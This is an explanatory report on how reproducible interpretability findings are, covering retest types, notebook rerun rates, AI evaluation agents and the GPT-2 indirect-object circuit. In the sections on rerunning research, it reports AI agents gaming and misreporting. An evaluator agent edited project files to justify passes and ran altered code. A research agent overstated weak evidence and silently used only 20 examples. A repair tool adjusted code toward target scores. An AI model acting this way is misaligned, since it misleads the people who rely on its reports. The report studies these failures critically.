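# How Reproducible Are Interpretability Findings About Neural Networks?

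## What it means to reproduce a finding about a network's internals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using data. Nobody writes down the rules the trained network follows, so interpretability research tries to recover them by examining the network's internal computation as well as its outputs. Most of the findings are claims about parts of the network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model continues with "Mary", and the paper attributes this to a named set of components, including three that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.

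A second team could check a finding about GPT-2 small in several ways. It could run the original code, try the same analysis on other sentences, write its own software, train the model again from scratch, or look for the same components in another model. These checks test different things, so a claim can pass one and fail another.

### The parts and the tools

GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it does so, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna" in the text changes the activations at that token and at later ones, but not the weights.

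Each token has a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, that passes through the model's twelve layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the final stream is the starting value plus all the layers' outputs. This is why researchers can talk about a single component's contribution.

An *attention head* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer. At the final "to" in the sentence about Mary, a head in a late layer puts most of its attention weight on the token "Mary" and writes that name into the stream at that position.

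A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The circuit for the Mary sentence has heads that detect the repeated name, heads that turn attention away from it, and heads that copy the remaining name.

A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations said to stand for one concept or pattern. If a model has a feature for French, activations on French text should point strongly in that direction, and adding the direction to other activations should push the output towards French. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

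A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that high accuracy does not show that the model uses that information.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the contribution to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over other inputs, which erases the information that varies between inputs (which name the head carries) but keeps what is constant (that it carries a name). If the copying heads matter, ablating them should reduce the lead of "Mary" over "John".

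*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on the Mary sentence, runs it again with three unrelated names, and inserts one head's activation from the second run into the first. The head's importance is then

importance = M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is some measure of success, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A large drop means that the head carried something the task needed.

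### Six retests

The retests below run from the one that changes least to the one that changes most.

| Retest | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing on purpose, though perhaps the machine | Code, data, seeds, network |
| Resampling the input data | The example inputs | Code, method, network |
| New method seed | The random starting point of the analysis tool | Code, data, network |
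| Reimplementation | The code | The method as described, the network |
| New model seed | The trained weights | Architecture, training data, method |
| Transfer | The model: its size, design or training data | The claim |

A failed *rerun* is mostly evidence about the software. Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*, adopt a scheme in which only hardware can explain a different result if the implementation and data are really the same. A rerun can therefore disagree with the original even when nobody has made a mistake. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways of detecting interventions that produce the right output by the wrong route. Running one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor moved several of its detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect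 separation. The paper traces the gap to numerical steps that give different results on different machines, so it reports only averages over many configurations.

*Resampling* matters because a claim about a kind of sentence rests on a finite set of examples. As Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, researchers want to know a connection's average patching effect over all inputs of the relevant kind. They estimate that average from a sample, then keep the connections that score above a cut-off. Small errors in the estimate can therefore change which connections are kept. If the cut-off is 0.10, a connection that scores 0.11 on one sample and 0.09 on the next is included in the first circuit but not the second.

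Méloux and colleagues drew 100 datasets from the original examples, with replacement, and ran the whole circuit search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The circuits differed a good deal. Approximation didn't cause all of this variation, since exact patching effects in GPT-2 small already varied widely from one input to the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes some of the variation to other causes. Its new search method gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as the older method's, at similar faithfulness (how closely a circuit on its own matches the whole network), and the paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. So when a circuit fails to reproduce under resampling, the sample may have been too small, the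 estimator may have been too noisy, or the "task" may have been several tasks.

A *new method seed* changes the random numbers from which an SAE or a probe starts training, but leaves the studied network unchanged. Barez and colleagues propose scoring reproducibility across seeds by matching the features from each pair of runs and averaging their agreement. If a feature appears under one seed but not others, the tool played a large part in producing it, and the network alone does not determine it.

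A study can easily mix this retest with resampling. In a replication with three seeds, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used one number to set both the probe's starting point and the split of the data into training and test examples. This is a reasonable way to measure the total spread, which was the aim, but it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from each cause.

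*Reimplementation* means writing the method again from its description. Someone who rebuilds each step has a fair chance of noticing a bug that a rerun would repeat. Failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the old code, the new code, or an incomplete description. The description can leave out small choices, such as whether to combine scores by their mean or median, or whether the patched activation comes from an altered sentence or an average. When Méloux and colleagues varied several such choices together in GPT-2 small, they got many different circuits for a single task, which was to name a year later than the one in the prompt. A second team that guesses wrong about one of these choices could miss the published circuit even if both teams' code is correct.

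A *new model seed* means training the studied network again with the same architecture and data but different random initial weights and usually a different order of examples. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about an artifact (one trained network) from claims about the procedure that produced it. To let others test claims about the procedure, they trained and released 25 copies of BERT, a widely studied language model from Google. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips, and computing requirements like these are a large part of why most studies examine a single network.

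If a finding does not reappear in a retrained network, that may only show that the claim was about one network. Wang and colleagues' claim is about GPT-2 small, so a retrained version that solved the task with a different circuit would refute only the broader claim that this kind of training produces this circuit. Researchers also have to decide what counts as finding the same thing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect head 6 of layer 9 to do the same job in two training runs. He suggests comparing what heads do, how deep in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they interact with other parts, and where they lie in the space of weights.

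"Stable across seeds" can refer to method seeds or model seeds. A new method seed reruns the method on the same network, while a new model seed produces a new network to study. SAE training might find the same features every time on one network and none of them in another network trained with a different seed. If a team trains a fresh SAE on each new network, any disagreement mixes both kinds of variation, so the team needs to know how much SAEs vary on one network before it can say anything about differences between networks.

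*Transfer* tests the claim on a different model. A failure limits the claim's scope, though it may also mean that the new model is too small or that the tools available for it are too weak to find what is there. Success can be partial. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested a published result about rhyme planning on open models and reproduced the shape of the original intervention curve, but did not find the internal features that the original study had described. The paper notes that "Getting the curve is not the same as getting the circuit" and asks reproducibility studies to state which of the two they have reproduced.

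Following the list in order also makes a failed reproduction easier to explain. Gundersen and Kirkpatrick (2022) observe in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* that it is hard to identify the cause of a failed reproduction without a framework. If a team writes new code, applies it to a new model with new data and does not reproduce the finding, it learns little about why.

### The same words in other fields

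None of these names is standard. In 2016, Goodman and colleagues proposed a widely used scheme that separates methods, results and inferential reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means repeating the same procedures on the same data, and inferential reproducibility means reaching the same scientific conclusion. Definitions of results reproducibility vary. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) defines it as obtaining corroborating results from a new study that follows the same methods. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023) defines it as obtaining the same results from procedures and data matched as closely as possible to the original.

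Computer scientists disagree on which of "reproducibility" and "replicability" means which. The Association for Computing Machinery now applies "reproducibility" to a different team working with the same set-up and "replicability" to a different team working with a different set-up. Some researchers swapped their earlier definitions to match, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024). ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, for a 2026 conference on information retrieval, reverses the two definitions. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability, but its statistical tier groups new random seeds with new data splits, which is too coarse when a seed may belong to either the tool or the network. From here on, this report uses "reproduce" as the general word and gives the specifics in the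 name of each retest.

Reproductions also differ in what has to match. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, follow Gundersen in distinguishing between getting the same outcome, the same analysis and the same interpretation. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), for example, an automated evaluator repeated a circuit analysis that an AI research agent had done. The two circuits overlapped, but the score for how well the circuit tracked the model was 0.72 instead of 0.66 in all three evaluation runs. Whether this counts as a successful reproduction depends on whether the original claim was about the circuit or the score.

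### Why a reproducible result can still be wrong

Suppose a head adds nearly the same list of numbers to the residual stream whatever the sentence, and later layers have come to depend on that constant. Zero ablation removes the constant, the model fails, and a researcher concludes that the head carries the name. Rerunning the experiment, resampling the dataset, or carefully reimplementing the method with zero ablation will give the same result, but the conclusion is false. Mean ablation would have exposed the error because it leaves the constant in place. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation partly for this reason.

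*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study of a dead fish, describes an experiment in which 300 sentences from film reviews were run through a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple probe on the activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, because random weights preserve some information about the words in the input. However often this result is repeated, it shows only that sentiment can be read from the activations, not that the network has learned to represent it.

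Another problem is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation. Large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, so incompatible circuits may fit the data equally well. A search method with a fixed bias will pick the same circuit every time, but this consistency reflects the bias.

Researchers therefore need controls, which are comparisons where a sound method should find nothing. They can run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, or ablate as many randomly chosen heads as the circuit contains. For probes, they can assign random labels to the inputs and train a second probe on those. If the first probe reaches 90% accuracy and the second 85%, the first is only five points more accurate than a probe that memorised noise. For this reason, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, encouraged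 entrants to its 2026 reproducibility challenge to examine random and trivial baselines.

A control's result can also depend on its random seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen heads from Pythia 1B, an open language model, and the measured score rose from 4.05% to 36.05%, although this control should have had little effect. Eight more random draws averaged 8.02%, and none exceeded 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, another open model, the draws stayed within about one percentage point of each other, and the original draw was typical. The paper recommends using at least five seeds when a control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

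## Whether the published code still runs

A rerun involves no deliberate changes, so it should be the easiest retest to pass. The largest measurements of how often reruns succeed come from outside interpretability and cover Jupyter notebooks, which researchers in many fields, including interpretability, use to share their analyses. A notebook is a file containing explanatory text, blocks of code called cells, and any output from the author's last run of each cell. Because the file includes the old output, a program can rerun the cells and compare the results. This has let software engineers test hundreds of thousands of notebooks.

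### How many notebooks rerun

In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected 1,450,071 notebooks from GitHub. They discarded broken, empty and duplicate files, then kept the 863,878 Python notebooks whose cell numbering showed one clear order of execution. Of these, 208,323 (24.11%) ran to the end without an error, and 34,836 (4.03%) also reproduced the output saved in the file. Later papers quote these two percentages, which count 75,059 notebooks that never started because the software they listed would not install. Without those notebooks, the share that ran to the end rises to 26%.

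Later papers report these figures differently. Samuel and König-Ries (2021), in *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*, treat 4.03% as a share of the notebooks that finished. That would mean about 8,400 notebooks matched, but over four times as many did, or 17% of those that finished. *Socially Informed Jupyter Notebook Quality* puts success in large-scale studies between 4.90% and 15.04%, a range that contains neither of the original figures. The 1.4 million in the original abstract is also easy to misuse, because it is the number of notebooks collected, not the number run.

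Many of those notebooks had nothing to do with research. Samuel and Mietchen applied much the same procedure to notebooks that accompany biomedical papers, and could not get most of them through every step.

| Step | Notebooks left | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Found through 3,467 papers | 27,271 | 100% |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 83% |
| Attempted | 15,817 | 58% |
| Required software installed | 10,388 | 38% |
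| Finished without an error | 1,203 | 4.4% |
| Output identical to the original | 879 | 3.2% |

The success rate is therefore 3.2% among all notebooks found, 5.6% among those attempted, 8.5% among those whose software installed, and 73% among those that finished. Someone who downloads a paper's notebook and tries to run it should expect a success rate of about 5.6%, while the 73% indicates how far to trust the output once the code does run. An earlier run of the same pipeline, in 2021, produced identical output in 5.9% of 4,169 attempts, so the rate changed little in two years.

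The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. About three quarters of the notebooks came from repositories (project folders) that held ten or more, and one missing package can stop every notebook in a repository from running.

Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, studied code that is closer to interpretability work. They collected 171,075 notebooks from 79 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to train the most accurate model. They kept the 12,720 that had once run successfully on Kaggle in ten minutes or less, using only the competition's own data. On a recent version of Kaggle's software, only 4,501 of these (35.4%) came within 10% of their original score, even though this test was much easier than the other two because every notebook was known to have worked once.

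### What goes wrong

Most failures have ordinary causes. In the GitHub sample, 29% of attempts stopped because Python could not load a package, 15% because the code used an undefined variable, and 13% because a file was missing or unreadable. Among the biomedical notebooks, package problems stopped 42% of attempts and file problems stopped 8%.

Undefined variables often come from the way people use notebooks. An author can run the cells in any order, run one twice, or delete one whose effects remain in memory. If she deletes the cell that defined a variable, the notebook keeps working for her until she restarts it, but fails for everyone else. Among notebooks with a clear execution order, Pimentel and colleagues found that 36% had cells run out of sequence and 77% had gaps in the numbering, which appear when someone reruns or deletes a cell.

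Unedited code can also break when the libraries it uses change. One of the Kaggle notebooks used XGBoost, a machine-learning library, to train a classifier on categories numbered 1 to 7. Newer versions of XGBoost require the numbering to start at 0, so the notebook now fails at the training step.

Jin and colleagues tried reinstalling old software versions for all 12,720 notebooks and reproduced 35.1%, slightly fewer than with current software. Some of the old environments would not install, and more notebooks ran out of time. But Kaggle no longer offers its software images from more than two years back, so the team had to infer each notebook's versions from its submission date. The result shows that guessing versions this way doesn't work well, but installing the original versions might still help.

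The biomedical data give some reason to think that a proper record helps. Only one of the 324 notebooks that finished with different output came with a list of the software it needed, compared with hundreds of the 879 that finished with identical output. This is a correlation, and careful authors probably differ in other ways too, but the gap is large. Having a list doesn't guarantee that the code will run, however. In the GitHub sample, notebooks with a list failed on missing packages more often than notebooks without one (45% against 31%). Many lists were incomplete, and for notebooks with no list the researchers had installed a large bundle of scientific software that probably covered more of what the code needed.

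A notebook can also run to the end and still produce results that differ from its saved output, because it draws random numbers without a fixed seed or reads data that has since changed. For interpretability, this is more worrying than a crash because there is no error message.

### How strict a rerun should be

Requiring identical output is arguably too strict, because a cell that prints the date or its own running time will almost never match. Among the GitHub notebooks that finished with some different output, half still matched in at least 47% of their cells.

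Requiring code to finish without an error can also be too strict. Of the 4,501 Kaggle successes, 1,494 raised an error, perhaps while drawing a chart, but still produced a score close to the original. If Jin and colleagues had required an error-free run, their success rate would have dropped from 35.4% to 23.6%. The criterion alone changes the rate by about twelve percentage points here, so it is a mistake to compare rates across studies without checking which criterion each one used.

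Pimentel and colleagues ran the cells in the order of their saved numbers and skipped any that the author had not run, whereas most people would start at the top and work down. They acknowledge that this choice may have caused some of the undefined variables and contributed to the very low 4.03%. Samuel and Mietchen ran everything from top to bottom, and undefined variables stopped only 2.5% of their attempts. This suggests that execution order caused some of the earlier errors but doesn't prove it, because Samuel and Mietchen recorded only the first error in each notebook, and more of their notebooks than of Pimentel's had already failed on packages.

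Many authors also never meant their notebooks for anyone else. About 22% of the distinct GitHub notebooks contained words like "homework" or "course". Of the notebooks that authors had run, 15% already had an error message in their saved output. The study would count a perfect rerun of one of these as a failure, because it would raise the same error.

These objections may explain much of the GitHub result, but they apply much less to published research. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) took 19 notebooks from code released with papers that *Nature* published in 2024. They set each one up by hand, ran it from top to bottom, and spent up to an hour on any remaining errors. Two notebooks gave the expected results, and two more might have with more time. The other 15 failed, 11 of them because data files were missing. A person can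 often track down a missing package, but not a dataset that the authors never released. The team stopped sampling once new notebooks brought no new kinds of failure, so the sample is useful for identifying causes but gives a poor estimate of the failure rate.

Many failures are shallow when the data are available. Jin and colleagues gave 7,402 of the failed Kaggle notebooks to an automated repair tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it brought 5,492 of them within 10% of their original score, at about 31 cents each. However, the tool had access to the original score, and one of its three kinds of repair changes the code to bring the new score closer to the original. A match obtained this way is weaker evidence that the original code produced its score, and it is no longer a rerun because the code has changed.

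### Rerunning interpretability research

*The Story is Not the Science*, from February 2026, introduces MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that evaluate interpretability projects by reading their reports and running their code. The agents use Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. The test covered 30 projects. An AI research agent had produced 20 of them: 10 attempts to rediscover published results, such as the circuit for the Mary sentence, and 10 answers to open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other 10 were human-written code repositories for research papers.

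For each project, the evaluator filled in a yes-or-no checklist on coherence (for example, whether the conclusions match the results), reproducibility, and generalisation to new models or data. To test reproducibility, one agent redid the work using the plan and the code, without seeing the report. Another agent compared the new results with the report, allowing numbers to differ by up to 5%. The evaluator assessed every project three times. Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists, one person per project, and agreed with the evaluator on more than 80% of the items.

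Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and projects failed the execution checks 60% of the time on average. These figures don't show that almost nothing in the field reproduces, because two thirds of the projects were unpublished work by an AI agent. The execution checks also cover more than whether the code runs. One of them, for instance, is whether any block of code repeats another, and on that item the human reviewers agreed with the evaluator only 30% to 40% of the time. In the agent's projects, the agent had fixed many of the errors a few blocks later. Because a project failed a check if it failed in any one of the three passes, a single harsh reading could also produce a failure.

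"At least one failure" is also a demanding standard when there are many checks. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of their checks on average. If a project passes each of ten independent checks with that probability, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − 0.789¹⁰ ≈ 0.91.

Real checks are not independent, but the example shows how a project can pass most of them and still be among the 90%.

One human-written repository, for a method that removes concepts from language models, lacked the code for the paper's probing experiments and for the attacks meant to recover the removed concept. Another, for a paper on how models keep track of what characters believe, contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket. Outsiders can't rerun those experiments with the code as it stands, but neither fault is evidence that the papers' main results are wrong.

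The code ran without trouble for the circuit whose score came out as 0.72 instead of 0.66. The research agent had computed the correlation between the circuit's output and the full model's on only the first 20 examples, and had not mentioned this. The evaluator followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The scores differed because the code did not match its description, so rerunning the original code would have given 0.66 again and would not have revealed the mismatch. The project's human reviewer had found nothing wrong.

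The research agent failed worse when it tried to rediscover the indirect-object circuit. The circuit it proposed kept −4.2% of the model's performance on the task, so on its own the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The paper suggests that the agent may have relied on its memory of the published result.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. But in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and even when instructed to run the exact code, it occasionally ran an altered copy. These are serious faults in a tool meant to rerun code. The human reviewers rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5, though they had also co-written the paper. Running the code did help, since the evaluator's agreement with the reviewers fell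 to about 45% when it could only read.

### When an AI agent does the replicating

Agents make this kind of checking faster. The reviewers took more than three hours on average to check a human-written repository, while MechEvalAgent took about one. It is less clear how much evidence an agent's successful replication provides. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it against six published circuit analyses. They gave the agent each circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and it had to work out what each component does by designing its own experiments, such as activation patching. Another language model, GPT-5, then judged which of the published descriptions each answer matched.

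The agent and a simpler system, which received a fixed batch of experimental results and answered in one go, both came fairly close to the published analyses. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or a score based only on final answers doesn't capture what they added. Haklay and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, which the score didn't count.

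Memorisation is the bigger problem. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what they do, without running any experiments. It had given no sign of recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary. Its replication was imperfect, so an imperfect match doesn't prove that an agent worked the answer out. Claude could also guess an algorithm close to the published one for a task that involves tracking which object is in which box. Researchers have analysed only a few behaviours in this much detail, and a good guess can reproduce much of a published finding.

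To see how much the agent relied on evidence, the team corrupted the results of its experiments on the indirect-object task. Each result became

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result,

so that α = 0 leaves the evidence intact and α = 1 destroys it. Accuracy barely moved until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. The drop means that the agent was using its experiments, at least in part. The flat stretch is harder to read. Memory could have filled in for the damaged evidence, or enough of the original pattern could have survived the noise, and the test can't separate the two.

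The published answers can be wrong too. An earlier study had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A benchmark that treats the published label as correct would score the agent's finding as an error.

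One proposed check doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five tasks, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore capture some real structure, although the one that scored 0.02 is only weakly coherent by this measure. The check can rank groupings, but it can't show whether the description attached to a group is right.

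MechEvalAgent hides the report from agents that rerun published work, which is a sensible precaution, but it can't hide what the underlying model learned in training. Three of the ten published results in MechEvalAgent's test set, including the indirect-object circuit, are also among the tasks Haklay and colleagues used. An agent's agreement with a finding is much stronger evidence when the finding is too recent for the model to have seen, or when the agent stops agreeing after someone scrambles the data.

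## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit for the Mary sentence is a good test case because later teams changed different parts of the original analysis. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that it is the most studied circuit in any language model. They changed the experiment used to score it, and Méloux and colleagues ran an automated circuit search on resampled sentences. Both changes affected the results considerably. Two papers from 2026 give reasons to think the underlying mechanism is more stable than the circuits that searches find.

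### The circuit and its score

Wang and colleagues published the circuit in 2022. They generated sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. In every sentence one name appears twice and another once, and the right answer is the name that appears once.

The 2022 study measured success by the *logit difference*, the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and "Mary" scored higher 99.3% of the time. That percentage doesn't account for the other words the model could choose. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still compares its findings with the 2022 circuit, gives the model's accuracy on the task as 79.7%. Different sentences or a stricter definition of success could explain the gap.

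A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In the table, "S" stands for the subject, the repeated name.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
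| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
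| Backup name-mover heads | The final "to" | Copy the name if the usual name movers are missing |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. This form of activation patching changes a head's contribution only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from the head to the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference most. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

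Path patching then led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, that influence where the name movers attend. When the team patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position that the duplicate-token and induction heads output reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing which name was repeated, but not its position, had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads seem to pass on the location of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

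The evidence for some classes of attention heads is weaker. Wang and colleagues write that they skipped further checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also didn't analyze the MLP layers, which process each token separately, although the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first one.

To score the whole circuit, the team mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages from sentences that contain three different names. The remaining circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, so

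faithfulness = (3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 ≈ 87%.

This number is easy to overrate, because a circuit can score well while missing parts that the model would use if something else failed. In the original paper's tests, a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, scoring better than the circuit the team preferred. When the team removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

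Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform similarly. They did when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The 2022 paper reports this failure plainly, but people who cite the circuit tend to remember a different result, that the circuit alone recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

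### Changing the ablation

Miller and colleagues wrote a software library, AutoCircuit, and used it to score published circuits in several ways. They list six choices involved in ablating a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to substitute, at which token positions, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

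Ablating a *node* replaces a head's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an *edge*, the connection between two components, replaces that output for only one of those later components. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so their test left open some routes that the circuit was supposed to exclude.

The result also depends on the value that replaces a head's activation. Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers can use resample ablation, which inserts the head's activation from a single other sentence, here one with three different names. Like mean ablation, it keeps whatever is constant across the sentences. Zero ablation removes this too, so the circuit would also have to include the components that make the model output a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines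 the task.

| Choice | Original test | Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Nodes | Edges | Higher |
| Replacement value | Mean | Resampled | Lower |
| Token positions | Only those outside the circuit | All positions | Lower |
| Sentences in the average | About seven per template | More | Higher as the number grows |
| Order of the names | Both orders together | "John and Mary" only | Higher than for "Mary and John" |
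| Final calculation | Ratio of two averages | Average of the ratios | Higher |

The original score was 87%. With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median rose to well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did. The circuit probably leaves out something that normally reduces the model's tendency to favor that answer. The overshoot is awkward for Wang and colleagues because this version of the test most closely matches what they proposed. The drop in score from mean to resample ablation was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges.

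The seemingly minor choice in the last row of the table can change the result a lot. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.75, so the original formula gives 100%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. Scores on real sentences varied even more, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average, but not on many individual sentences.

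Miller and colleagues showed the effect of zero ablation on tiny transformers rather than on GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had found it noisy. A compiler builds these transformers from a known program, so the correct circuit isn't in doubt. One of them calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". The connection from the input to its one working attention head carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. An earlier benchmark had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one, which lowered the scores of three search methods that relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the resampling circuit instead, all three could recover it perfectly.

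The 87% depends on both the circuit and the method used to test it, so it shouldn't be compared with a score from another paper unless the methods match. This doesn't mean that Wang and colleagues miscalculated. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a different method might have led the original team to a different circuit, but they didn't test that on GPT-2 small, where they rescored the published circuit without searching for a new one.

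### Resampling the sentences

Méloux and colleagues did run new searches, with an automated method that scores every edge by patching it. For one edge *e* and one sentence, the score is

S(e) = Y(patched run) − Y(clean run),

where Y is the logit difference. In the patched run, edge *e* carries the value it would have had on an altered sentence. If patching an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0, its score is −0.5.

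Exact scores are expensive. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this scheme, and each needs two runs per sentence, so 100 sentences would take about 6.5 million runs. Most searches therefore use a shortcut called *edge attribution patching*. It measures how steeply Y changes as the edge's value changes, then assumes that the slope stays constant:

S(e) ≈ (altered value − clean value) × slope of Y at the clean value.

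A few runs per sentence then give estimates for every edge at once. These estimates are poor when the slope changes between the two sentences, so a refined version, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between them.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact scores across sentences was often close to half the mean, and with the shortcut it often exceeded the mean.

To see how much this matters, the team ran EAP-IG on the 100 resampled (bootstrap) datasets and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. For example, two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges have 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 distinct edges, so their index is 60/140, or 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. Differences in size also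 lower the index, so a 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 0.5.

The study covered GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. It used the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement, and the "greater-than" task, in which the model names a later year. The error in this table is the share of examples on which the circuit's output differed from the full model's.

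| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | overlap 0.67, error 0.11 | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.34, 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00, 0.08 | 0.66, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| Greater-than | not reported | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.33, 0.21 |

The headline averages, an overlap of 0.561 and an error of 0.440, are bad, but they combine quite different situations. On the indirect-object task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model about two thirds of the time. A circuit that wrong isn't much of a finding, so its instability reflects the search more than the model. Some of these circuits were also tiny. Under seven different settings, the search on the instruction-following model returned between 3 and 12 edges for this task, and two six-edge circuits that differ by a single edge have an index of only 0.71. In the agreement results for Llama, the circuits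 were fairly stable but wrong at least three quarters of the time.

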